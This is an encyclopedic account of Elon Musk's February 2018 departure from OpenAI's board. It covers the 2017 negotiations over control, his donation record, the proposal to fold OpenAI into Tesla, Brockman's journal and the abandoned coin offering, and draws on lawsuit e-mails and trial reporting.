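# Elon Musk's February 2018 departure from the OpenAI board

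## The February 2018 announcement and the first explanations

Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, co-founded the artificial intelligence laboratory OpenAI in December 2015 and left its board in February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that his departure would remove a potential conflict with Tesla's work on AI. Musk later gave other reasons, and journalists reported still others. E-mails released through his lawsuit against OpenAI show that before he left, he and the other founders had failed to agree on who would control the organization and whether it should join Tesla. Few people outside OpenAI paid much attention to any of this until it released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

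### OpenAI and its board

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company that would work for humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). It would encourage its researchers to publish, and it would share any patents with the world. Its backers, including Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business, had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. By July 2017 it had 55 staff, whose projects included a program that played the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand that could turn a Rubik's cube.

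Musk wanted OpenAI to rival Google. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson (2023) recounts how Musk tried and failed to stop Google from buying the AI laboratory DeepMind, a deal that became public in January 2014. Musk thought Google's co-founder Larry Page was careless about the dangers of AI. Musk then turned to Sam Altman, the president of Y Combinator, which funds and coaches startups, and the two decided over dinner in Palo Alto to start a rival laboratory.

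Musk and Altman became co-chairs. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning scientist from Google, became research director, and Greg Brockman, previously chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same job at OpenAI, Fortune (2015) reported. Shivon Zilis was not a founder but acted as a "liaison" between Musk and OpenAI, according to OpenAI's post *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). She wrote up the other founders' worries for Musk and told them his views. She later joined OpenAI's board, and Isaacson identifies her as an executive at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and the mother of two of his children.

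A nonprofit has no owners, and a donation does not give the donor a vote. Its directors have final authority, vote as equals and owe a legal duty to the charity's stated purpose. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the court documents and OpenAI's own releases, includes a November 2015 e-mail in which Altman outlined OpenAI's version of this structure to Musk. He proposed a board of himself, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders elected by a majority of the board. The bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity".

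A seat on OpenAI's board carried real power, but the other directors could outvote a co-chair, however much money he had given. A director who left had no shares to keep or sell, so Musk gave up his formal say in OpenAI when he gave up his seat.

### The notice of 20 February 2018

OpenAI (2018) announced the departure in a post titled "OpenAI supporters", which is mostly about fundraising. It opens by welcoming new donors, including Gabe Newell of the games company Valve, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Olympic athletes Ashton Eaton and Brianne Theisen-Eaton. Hoffman was increasing his contribution, and three people were becoming advisors. The paragraph ends with two sentences about Musk, introduced by "Additionally". He would leave the board but "continue to donate and advise the organization". OpenAI wrote that because Tesla was becoming more focused on AI, his departure would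 "eliminate a potential future conflict for Elon".

In the announcement, OpenAI also said it wanted more funders because its "next phase" would mean spending more on people and computing power. The board now consisted of Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and Holden Karnofsky, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and OpenAI planned to add another director soon.

Strictly speaking, the sentence about the conflict gives a consequence of Musk's leaving, not a reason for it. The words "potential" and "future" also place the conflict some way off, which makes it an odd reason to resign that week. Reporters made the conflict the reason themselves. The next day, Huddleston (2018) wrote in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group* that Musk was leaving "due to potential conflicts" with his work at Tesla. Nearly five years later, Fortune (2022) still reported that he had resigned over "possible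 conflicts of interest".

The promise of advice was loosely kept, but the promise of money was not. In April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, and Musk answered "Sounds fine". Altman also sent him a research update that December. On 25 March, five weeks after the notice of Musk's resignation, Zilis wrote to Musk that he was "still technically on the board" and needed to send Altman a one-line resignation effective 20 February. She named Adam D'Angelo, the co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora, as the likely replacement, and he did join. Altman was willing to have Zilis on the board too, but she thought it best to stay off it for the time being and be "an ambiguous advisor".

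### Musk's own reasons

Musk set out his reasons on Twitter a year later, in response to news coverage that tied him to GPT-2, an OpenAI program that wrote plausible text. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news. In posts reproduced by the Daily Caller News Foundation (2019), Musk said that he had not been closely involved "for over a year" and had no "mgmt or board oversight".

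Musk then explained that he had left because he needed to deal with "a painfully large number of engineering & manufacturing problems" at Tesla and SpaceX, as Gismatullin (2019) reported for Bloomberg in *Elon Musk Left OpenAI to Focus on Tesla, SpaceX*. He added that Tesla was competing with OpenAI for some of the same people and that he "didn't agree with some of what OpenAI team wanted to do". Together, he wrote, these reasons made it "just better to part ways on good terms". Some readers thought he was announcing a new resignation. Christian, in *Elon Musk Quits Research Group That Built "Fake News" Generator*, guessed that the decision had more to do with time management than with ideology.

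This account is fuller and franker than the 2018 notice. Musk reduced the conflict with Tesla to competition over hiring and mentioned a disagreement, which the notice had not. But he did not say what the disagreement was about, and with GPT-2 in the news, readers could easily have assumed it concerned safety or publication. He also left out how poorly he rated OpenAI's chances. Less than two months earlier, on 26 December 2018, he had written to Sutskever and Brockman that, without dramatic change, the probability of OpenAI being relevant next to Google was "0%. Not 1%."

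From 2020, Musk spoke publicly about what OpenAI had become and mostly stopped giving reasons for leaving. In February 2020, the journalist Karen Hao published an investigation in *MIT Technology Review* that described OpenAI as retreating from its promises of transparency. Musk responded that OpenAI "should be more open" and that his confidence on safety "is not high", Business Insider reported. He singled out Dario Amodei, then a senior figure at OpenAI and later a co-founder of its rival Anthropic. Inverse, covering the same criticism, also noted the disagreement Musk had mentioned in 2019. Musk had not said that he left over secrecy, although reading the two remarks together could give that impression.

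Musk complained more loudly after ChatGPT came out. In December 2022, the month he cut off OpenAI's access to Twitter's data, he wrote that OpenAI had started as open source and nonprofit and that "Neither are still true", a post that Fortune picked up. In February 2023, by which time Microsoft had invested billions, he wrote that OpenAI was now a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft" and "Not what I intended at all". Hetzner (2023), in *Elon Musk lashes out at the ChatGPT sensation he helped create*, read this as Musk disowning his own creation. A month later Musk wrote that he was "still confused" about how a nonprofit he had given some $100 million had become a for-profit worth $30 billion, and asked why, if that was legal, everyone didn't do it. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk has watched Twitter plummet in value and OpenAI soar*, quoted Altman's answer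 on a podcast: "Most of that is not true, and I think Elon knows that". Altman also pointed out that Microsoft did not have a board seat.

None of these grievances can explain a departure in February 2018, because the events behind them came later. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in February 2019, set up its for-profit arm that March and took its first $1 billion from Microsoft later that year. Musk might have expected some of this, since the founders had discussed a for-profit OpenAI at length in 2017. But his complaint about openness fits poorly with his earlier position. In January 2016, Sutskever told the other founders that as AI came closer it would be "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup", according to e-mails released in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024).

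Two interviews in the spring of 2023 came closer to addressing the departure itself. In April, Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson, in an interview covered by Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023), that he had put a lot of effort into creating OpenAI and then "kind of took my eye off the ball", which makes his exit sound like a lapse of attention. In May, he told David Faber of CNBC (2023) that "I am the reason OpenAI exists", and compared its conversion to a profit-making company with a charity for saving the Amazon rainforest becoming a lumber business. Faber asked whether he should have gotten some control in return for his money. "Yeah, I fully admit to being a huge idiot here," Musk said, before describing how hopeless competing with Google had looked at the start.

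Musk had asked for control. In September 2017 he wrote to Sutskever that under the company structure he was proposing he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company". His answer to Faber was true in the narrow sense that he never got that control, but it would have left viewers thinking he had never asked for it. Of all his public statements, it is probably the most misleading about 2018.

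In November 2023, three months before he sued OpenAI, Musk discussed the company again with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit. According to the transcript by Rev (2023), he suggested renaming OpenAI "super closed source for maximum profit AI", admitted to "mixed feelings" about Altman, and again gave no reason for having left. He also gave a new explanation for his own restraint, saying that he could have built a leading AI company but "held off on doing anything on AI" because he could not tell whether the good or the bad would win out. This is hard to reconcile with January 2018, when he told the other founders that "a major expansion of Tesla AI" was one of only two ways forward he could see.

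### Semafor and Isaacson

On 24 March 2023, the news site Semafor published the first detailed challenge to the official reason, after speaking to eight people with knowledge of the break. By their account, Musk told Altman in early 2018 that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google, and proposed to take control and run it himself. Altman, Brockman and others refused. A power struggle followed, Altman took on the title of president, and Musk left and reneged on a large planned donation. OpenAI declined to comment, and Musk did not respond to Semafor's request.

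Semafor treated the Tesla conflict as at least partly real, since Tesla had already hired away Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. But few people at OpenAI believed that this was why Musk was leaving, and staff reacted badly to a farewell speech he gave at the office, which was mostly about the conflict. OpenAI's December 2024 post describes that meeting with a different emphasis. In its account, Musk urges the team to pursue billions of dollars a year and says that he will pursue advanced AI at Tesla, the only vehicle he believed could raise that kind of money. Both versions could be accurate. If Musk said he was leaving to build advanced AI at Tesla, the conflict was real and more than the "potential" one described in the notice, but staff doubted that it had come before his decision to leave.

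Semafor's story changed how the press wrote about the exit within days. That weekend, Mollman wrote in *Fortune* that the Tesla conflict was the presumed reason, then gave Semafor's version as what had "actually" happened.

The e-mails have since confirmed the core of Semafor's report but corrected its dates. Musk sought control in August and September 2017. On 28 August, Zilis passed on to him a question from Brockman and Sutskever, "Is the requirement for absolute control?", and on 20 September Musk broke off the talks. He gave the warning about Google four months later, on 31 January 2018, when he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure". Semafor's sources, speaking five years afterwards, seem to have merged the two episodes, which makes his exit look like the direct result of a takeover bid that had failed only weeks earlier. In fact, he stayed on the board for five months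 after the talks collapsed. He had sought control of a new for-profit company that the founders were planning, whereas Semafor described a bid to take over the existing laboratory. He also first threatened to stop his funding during those talks, well before he left.

Isaacson, whose account came out that September, writes that Musk's determination to develop AI at his own companies caused the break. He says Musk tried to persuade Altman to fold OpenAI into Tesla, but the OpenAI team refused. Semafor's story doesn't mention this proposed merger, and the extract from Isaacson doesn't mention a demand for control.

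Isaacson's sources may partly explain his account of the break. He spent two years with Musk, according to GeekWire, and told Apple News that he had close access and that Musk could neither read the book in advance nor control the text. He quotes Musk and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis directly, and he describes an afternoon in Austin in March 2023 with Musk and Zilis, both of whom had been on the 2017 and 2018 emails. He names no source for the passage on the break itself. Isaacson was independent of Musk, but much of his material came from Musk's side, and a story about folding OpenAI into Tesla makes Musk look better than one about absolute control.

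OpenAI linked Musk's departure to a dispute over control in a post of 5 March 2024, days after he sued. "Elon wanted us to merge with Tesla or he wanted full control," it wrote, adding that he left saying Google needed a serious competitor and that he would build one himself. OpenAI was a defendant when it published the post, and it chose which e-mails to attach. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, three of the post's five named authors, had also been three of the four directors left on the board in February 2018, when OpenAI attributed Musk's exit to a potential future conflict.

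## The 2017 negotiations over control, and Musk's money

In July 2017 the founders began discussing whether to turn OpenAI into a company or set one up beside it. They had come to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, would cost more than donors would ever give. Musk agreed, and at times he was the most impatient of the four. The talks broke down on 20 September over how much power he would hold. By then he had stopped his largest donations.

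### The case for a company

Sutskever set out the costs in an e-mail to Musk and Brockman on 12 July 2017, which OpenAI later published. He wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. Researchers lose track of longer experiments, he argued, and if an experiment is shorter they use a bigger model, so the available hardware limits what anyone can discover. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips that train such models, and he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000. Sutskever wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. After that, spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially, though he thought a total of less than $10 billion would be enough for AGI.

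OpenAI's backers could have paid the first of those bills. The $10 billion was ten times everything they had pledged.

Sutskever also wanted exclusive access to chips from Cerebras, a hardware startup, and the next day he and Brockman talked to Musk about merging with it. The conversation turned to OpenAI's structure. Brockman told Zilis afterwards that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Musk had already suggested in November 2015 that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. On 21 July he forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it "another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a three-stage plan: nonprofit research until the end of 2017, a for-profit company doing research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at some unknown date. On 11 August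 OpenAI's program beat top players at one-on-one Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event".

Musk was still keen on the change in September. In notes of a call that month, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he calls it his top priority for the coming weeks and promises to work out the details of a "B-corp" the next day. The founders used that term loosely to mean a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. On Musk's instructions, his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered one in Delaware on 15 September under the name Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

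Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (2026), in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, wrote that Musk had insisted throughout the discussions that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". In the same notes, however, Musk uses that phrase for what OpenAI should become, which would also be a "B-corp or C-corp or something" (a C-corp is an ordinary company). He did say that keeping the moral high ground was vital and that the nonprofit should survive in some form. But he wanted a company, as his colleagues did, so he was not defending the nonprofit against them.

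### Musk's terms

On 28 August, Zilis relayed Brockman and Sutskever's first major concerns to Musk. They had told her that the control they could accept him having depended on how much time he gave the company. They would not accept one person having absolute control of AGI once it existed, and they wanted a guarantee that control would be shared more widely after the first two or three years. Zilis guessed that they would settle for shareholdings a little above a tenth of Musk's, although Brockman still leaned towards an equal split. Musk replied seven minutes later: "This is very annoying. Please encourage them to go start a company."

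The talks went on regardless. On 4 September Zilis texted Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50 and 60 percent. Musk also wanted to be chief executive.

OpenAI has since said that Musk argued he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, that he deserved a majority, and that he needed full control because going without it had hurt him before. He asked the others to check his references with people who had worked closely with him. One of them noted that Musk's Mars plans had also started as philanthropy and grown commercial, and that he tended to vilify people who quit his companies. In May 2026, Altman told a jury that when the conversation turned to succession, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

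All of this comes from people whom Musk was suing. When Brockman and Sutskever emailed their objections in September 2017, they wrote about his wish to be chief executive but mentioned neither Mars nor his children, which is a little surprising if the remark about succession was as alarming as Altman remembers. TechYes' *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*, a copy of The Verge's coverage, quotes Musk as saying "I don't recall" when asked at trial about discussions of that title. The 2017 email is much better evidence on this point than his testimony.

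Musk wrote out his plan for the board himself. In early September Zilis and Brockman understood that he would always have three seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was larger. On 13 September he asked Sutskever for four seats. Ordinary shareholders would elect three directors, in practice Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and the first round of investors, which Musk would dominate, would appoint the other four. Each new lead investor or ally would probably get a seat as well, and the founders would add some independent directors. Musk was aiming for a board of 12, or "probably more like 16" if it ended up deciding the fate of the world. He called a quarter of the votes his minimum comfort level.

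He then added a rule that nobody could join or leave the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed.

| Size of board | Musk's four seats | The four founders' seven seats | Votes needed to add or remove a director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 100% | 6 |
| 8 | 50% | 88% | 7 |
| 12 | 33% | 58% | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 44% | 15 |

Once Musk had filled his four seats, he would lose his majority as soon as an eighth director joined. But adding that director would take six of the seven votes, and the other founders had three between them, so at least three of Musk's own appointees would have to vote to end his majority. The rule also protected the other founders, since any two of them could stop him from packing the board. It protected Musk more, though, because a deadlock over new members would leave the board at seven, with him in charge. The other founders also could never have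 removed his directors without his consent.

Musk anticipated some of this. He wrote that his initial control "will change quickly" and that he did not expect to appoint his four directors immediately. In his experience, one vote almost never decided a fight on a board of good, smart people. He added that if everyone the founders had invited onto the board was truly against them, "we should probably lose".

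Even if votes hardly matter on most boards, that is a poor argument for giving one man a majority, because he would not need it. Brockman and Sutskever were worried about the rare case in which a vote would matter a great deal. In that case, they would have had only Musk's word that his control was temporary.

At trial he defended the terms in much the same way, saying that he had needed to make sure the company "would go in the right direction", that he was providing most of the capital, and that his majority would have shrunk quickly as investors joined. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) described the plan as four seats on a board of 12, but left out the stage the others objected to, when he would have had four of seven.

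### "Honest Thoughts"

Brockman and Sutskever nearly agreed. On 19 September they were considering their final commitment, which involved a non-solicit agreement (a promise not to recruit one another's staff), when they decided they had made a mistake. The next afternoon Sutskever e-mailed Musk and Altman on behalf of them both, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts".

They told Musk that they wanted to work with him so much that they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves easy to fire. But they objected that his structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said that he did not want such control, but the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him. He had told them that he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. They expected him to keep his power as the company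 got closer to AGI, whatever he intended at the time.

Musk had evidently argued that their freedom to leave was their greatest protection. They disagreed, because they thought that once a company was on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual who might walk out. Musk also feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared this fear, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, when they could design one that ruled this out. A smaller worry was about Tesla. If they bought Cerebras, Sutskever expected Musk to do it through Tesla, whose duty to its shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission.

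The part addressed to Altman is shorter but also critical. Brockman and Sutskever praised his judgment but wrote that they had not been able to fully trust it during the talks, because "we don't understand your cost function". In machine learning, a cost function measures what a system is designed to minimize, so they meant that they could not tell what he was after. Altman also wanted to be chief executive, and his reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

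They also criticized themselves for keeping quiet about their concerns, for fear of losing Musk and Altman as partners, and for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. As a result, they had thought their equity was good enough and had not pressed the question of control. Altman, by contrast, had "stood his ground" on who would control AGI in the long run. They asked for all four founders to meet that day.

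Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He told them they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would not fund it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. In a second message, he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were no longer on offer.

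He has since offered two explanations for what the others did, one of which is greed. He testified that they had gone back on an agreement and really wanted a company in which they owned as much as possible. Their admission about financial returns gives this some support, as do Brockman's private notes from that month, in which he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. But in the e-mail they offered to give up their equity, and their main complaint was about power. They quite possibly cared about both money and power.

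Musk's other explanation is that Altman first said he supported the proposal and then talked Brockman and Sutskever out of it. The e-mail shows that Altman had been resisting Musk's terms on control before they did, so he may well have influenced them. Brockman disclosed at trial that he held a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*. If he already had that stake in September 2017, it could have inclined him towards Altman.

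Even so, "Honest Thoughts" does not read as if Brockman and Sutskever had chosen Altman over Musk, since they wrote that they might lose both men. Altman did not act as if he had won, either. He replied the next morning that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", but on 22 September he told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, whose messages had been inconsistent and at times childish. He said he was stepping away for ten days to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

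That left OpenAI a nonprofit facing the same costs. Brockman and Sutskever told Zilis they wanted to carry on and knew they would have to guarantee that they would not leave to do something else. They believed a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions, though he said Karnofsky disliked the move to a for-profit and might give more if OpenAI dropped it. Altman suggested $100 million, but Karnofsky had not committed to that. Any of these sums would have paid for the next year or two of computing, but all fell far short of Sutskever's $10 billion.

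### What Musk promised and what he paid

In late 2015, Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. Musk told them they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". He proposed announcing $1 billion and wrote, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." OpenAI announced the $1 billion as a joint commitment from its backers, so Bloomberg's report that OpenAI had announced it as Musk's own pledge is not quite right. However, Musk's private guarantee made him responsible for any shortfall.

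Donations fell far short of the pledge. In its October 2025 motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) reported receiving about $133.2 million in total donations from 2016 to 2020. If anyone had called in the whole pledge, Musk would have owed around $900 million.

Musk actually gave about $38 million. Gonzalez Rogers broke this down into payments of $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020. Without the rent, the total is roughly $25 million, or five quarterly payments, which fits the "about one year" of such payments that Courthouse News reported from Birchall's testimony. PBS News' *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, an Associated Press story, says he gave the full $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. That cannot be right, since the rent continued until September 2020, but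 May 2017 is a plausible date for the last quarterly payment.

The next quarterly payment would then have been due in August, in the middle of the talks. Birchall had a payment ready when he learned that Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever he was pausing the money until they "came to terms" on how to proceed. AIChief's *We are now hearing about the pause in quarterly donations*, which reproduces another of The Verge's trial updates, quotes Birchall's e-mail about the pause. Index.vn's *Elon Musk admits in court that OpenAI would likely want to kill*, a less reliable account, says Birchall asked in August 2017 whether the payments should continue and Musk answered "Yes". Taken literally, that would mean Musk wanted to keep paying, which is hard to reconcile with the pause in Birchall's other e-mail or with Index.vn's own statement that the money had stopped that spring.

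The large payments had probably been on hold for weeks when Musk wrote on 20 September that he would "no longer fund OpenAI". His stated reason, that he did not want to finance someone else's startup, is reasonable for a donor to a charity but less convincing for August, when he expected to control the startup under discussion. Stopping the money until the others "came to terms" put pressure on them, whether or not that was his main purpose. OpenAI has written that Hoffman "bridged the gap" to cover salaries and operations, without giving an amount.

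Musk has given different figures for his donations to OpenAI. In 2023 he said he had given around $100 million. On the witness stand, he responded to questions about the $1 billion by talking about his reputation and ideas until the judge told him to answer. He then said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." No accounting of his cash gifts comes near $100 million, which would have been three-quarters of all donations to OpenAI through 2020.

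OpenAI said in March 2024 that Musk gave "less than $45M", which is compatible with $38 million. The lower number also fits OpenAI's other figures better, because it means other donors gave about $95 million of the $133.2 million, and OpenAI said they gave "more than $90M".

That makes Musk's share about 29 percent, but it had been much larger at the start. According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained in November 2017 that he had not expected to be "70% of the cash contributions". He had given some $28 million by then. If he was right about the percentage, OpenAI had raised only about $40 million in its first two years, and losing his $5 million a quarter would have hurt it.

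OpenAI's lawyers later argued that, legally, Musk had made none of these cash gifts, because he had paid first through Y Combinator's charitable arm and then through donor-advised funds. In a donor-advised fund, a sponsoring charity owns the money and the donor only recommends where it should go. This mattered to whether Musk could sue, but it has little bearing on who paid for OpenAI because, as Gonzalez Rogers noted, neither side could identify a case in which an intermediary had failed to pass his money on.

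OpenAI's promise in February 2018 was partly kept because Musk continued to pay its rent. He paid just under $10 million after leaving the board, about a quarter of everything he ever gave, and all of it went on office space. His last payment came on 14 September 2020. OpenAI (2025), in its counterclaims against him, understated this as "a few more contributions". TechYes reported that Musk testified to giving over $10 million after the others assured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. That is about right if he was counting from September 2017, although the money was rent on a building he was already paying for, not new gifts.

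The 2018 announcement said Musk would "continue to donate", but his main donations had stopped about nine months earlier and never resumed. Readers of the announcement had no way of knowing that they had stopped.

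## The Tesla proposal and the resignation, October 2017 to February 2018

Musk stayed on OpenAI's board for five months after the talks over control failed. He first tried to get Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit, then proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, which the other founders refused. During those months they were also trying to raise billions of dollars, and for a few weeks in January 2018 they thought they could do it by selling a digital currency.

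### Musk's terms for keeping the nonprofit

On 20 September Musk had said he would not fund OpenAI until Brockman and Sutskever made a firm commitment to stay. Early in October, Zilis told them Musk's terms, which according to OpenAI's January 2026 post were two more seats on the nonprofit's board, a promise not to quit for some time, and a promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, which covers Zilis's cross-examination in May 2026, gives the period as two years.

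If the board had the same five members as in early 2018, two more seats would have given Musk three votes out of seven, one short of the four-vote majority he had asked for in September.

Brockman and Sutskever considered the terms Musk was asking for in October but never accepted them. They doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money, and they saw that Musk would remain free to start a competitor while they were committed to the nonprofit. They also asked Zilis whether a public benefit corporation with Musk was still possible. She said Musk had told her it was, but not for another six to nine months, because he needed to concentrate on producing Tesla's Model 3.

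### OpenAI inside Tesla

A few weeks later, Musk told the others it was fortunate that the company had never been formed, because it could not have raised enough money. He now argued that OpenAI should join Tesla.

Musk does not seem to have settled on one form for the Tesla proposal. OpenAI has described a merger that would have immediately given it a billion-dollar budget, which would then grow exponentially. *Elon Musk tried to hire OpenAI founders to start AI unit* (2026), a report on trial evidence, describes other versions. OpenAI could become a Tesla subsidiary, or Musk could bring Altman, Brockman and Sutskever to Tesla to lead a new AI lab, perhaps with a seat for Altman on Tesla's board. The report dates the offer to 2018, but Zilis testified that the board seat was "on the table" around late 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury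 Told* (2026). Both dates may be right, since OpenAI says in its counterclaims that Musk proposed the move in late 2017 and again in early 2018.

As a Tesla subsidiary, OpenAI would at least have stayed intact, but if Tesla had hired its founders, the nonprofit would have lost the people who ran it. In every version, OpenAI's work would have gone to a company where Musk was chief executive, so the others would have been giving him much of the control they had just refused him. A seat on Tesla's board would have given Altman one vote there but would not have given the nonprofit a vote.

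The main argument for the move was money. According to Brockman's November notes, Musk told the others that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw a figure of $10 billion. He said he was good at getting people to part with their money and could raise $1 billion for Tesla in a week, "and have you seen that company's financials?"

It was a fair boast, but an odd one to make about the company that was supposed to pay for AGI. A billion dollars was more than seven times what OpenAI received in donations from 2016 to 2020. Tesla was struggling to meet its Model 3 production goals, and its falling share price threatened its future, as Semafor reported. It would have had to raise the money from investors and depend on their faith in Musk.

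Secrecy was another attraction. Zilis passed Musk's idea on to Sutskever in messages, suggesting that AGI work might be "buried" inside Tesla. *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) explains that this meant Tesla would not publish the work as open source. Zilis defended the idea in court, testifying that all four founders had believed they should avoid setting off an arms race in the early phase of AGI. If she was right about Musk, he was willing to give up openness for safety in 2017, which weakens his later complaints that OpenAI had become closed.

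In September, Sutskever had objected to buying Cerebras through Tesla because Tesla's duty was to its shareholders. That objection applies more strongly to moving the whole laboratory there. In November he also told the others that he did not want Tesla to be their only strategy. Altman was less concerned and could "imagine a way that works", depending on how much OpenAI would have to rely on Tesla. OpenAI says its staff did not want to work at Tesla, which was a practical problem because the laboratory had few assets besides its researchers.

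### Brockman's journal

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. They quoted parts of it in a court filing, and OpenAI responded in January 2026 by publishing longer extracts. Most of these extracts date from 6 November 2017, when the other founders were trying to decide what to do about Musk.

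According to Brockman's notes, Altman wanted Musk to stay on the board and "not go to war", and did not mind Musk pursuing AI inside Tesla as long as it did not become "weirdly competitive". Altman told Brockman and Sutskever that if a nonprofit would not make them happy, they should work out the company. Over breakfast, the two then concluded that "we truly want the b-corp". Brockman ranked a public benefit corporation with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to do something of their own third. They preferred the nonprofit to Tesla.

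He also wrote, "the true answer is that we want him out." He could not see them turning OpenAI into a for-profit without "a very nasty fight."

Musk reads Brockman's journal as proof of deceit. In his filing, he says the others "secretly had other plans" and quotes Brockman's remark that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they formed a company three months later "then it was a lie". He also quotes Brockman's admission that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk. After the judge cited the journal in sending the case to trial, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said there was substantial evidence of "knowingly false assurances", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

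OpenAI says the entry is about Musk's October terms. Brockman and Sutskever thought it would be deceitful to accept the terms and then form a company without his approval, so they did not accept them. OpenAI admits that they privately considered removing him from the board, which would have ended the deadlock over control, but says they dropped the idea. The same entry records Sutskever's feeling that they "morally should not be kicking elon out" and should try to make the nonprofit work.

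OpenAI has the better reading of the line about lying. Brockman was explaining why they could not promise to stay a nonprofit, so the passage is poor evidence that they had promised it. But OpenAI's reading does not account for another sentence, in which Brockman predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He planned to tell Musk that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. This was true, but it left out what he and Sutskever had decided over breakfast.

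OpenAI says their preference for a company was no secret and that they had shared it with Musk and his staff. Musk certainly knew they had wanted a company that included him. Brockman's sentence continues that they still wanted one "just without him". Musk's filing oddly ends the quotation before those three words, which are probably the most damaging in the sentence.

Brockman made the remark about stealing after a meeting with Musk that went better than he had expected. Musk thought they would fail to raise the money, but he encouraged them to try and offered to give up some of his own title if it would attract a donor. In November 2017, Brockman argued that it would be wrong to "steal" the nonprofit, by which he meant converting it to a company without Musk, and called that "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI did create a for-profit company without Musk sixteen months later, but he had left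 by then, and OpenAI says he declined its offer of equity.

### The coin offering

The founders agreed to try raising money for the nonprofit. Brockman thought they needed at most $150 million for 2018, and that more would not speed them up for the time being. For the longer term, they turned to an initial coin offering (ICO), in which an organization raises money by selling a new digital currency. Zilis later described OpenAI's version as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", so buyers would apparently have paid for computing time that OpenAI did not yet have.

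OpenAI says that in mid-January 2018 Musk congratulated the others on a successful fundraising round, agreed that they should hold an ICO to raise $10 billion, and told them they had solved the long-term funding problem. Because the plan involved a for-profit subsidiary, this account, if accurate, would weaken Musk's claim that he wanted OpenAI to stay a charity. However, none of the released e-mails from Musk contains such an endorsement. On 21 January Altman warned Musk that the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about the ICO and that he wanted to consult the whole staff. Musk replied "Absolutely", which shows only that he knew about the plan and had not yet rejected it.

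Musk rejected the ICO ten days later, saying that it would cause a massive loss of credibility for OpenAI and everyone associated with it. He did not object to the for-profit subsidiary. Brockman told him that the others had been coming to the same view of the ICO, and OpenAI dropped it.

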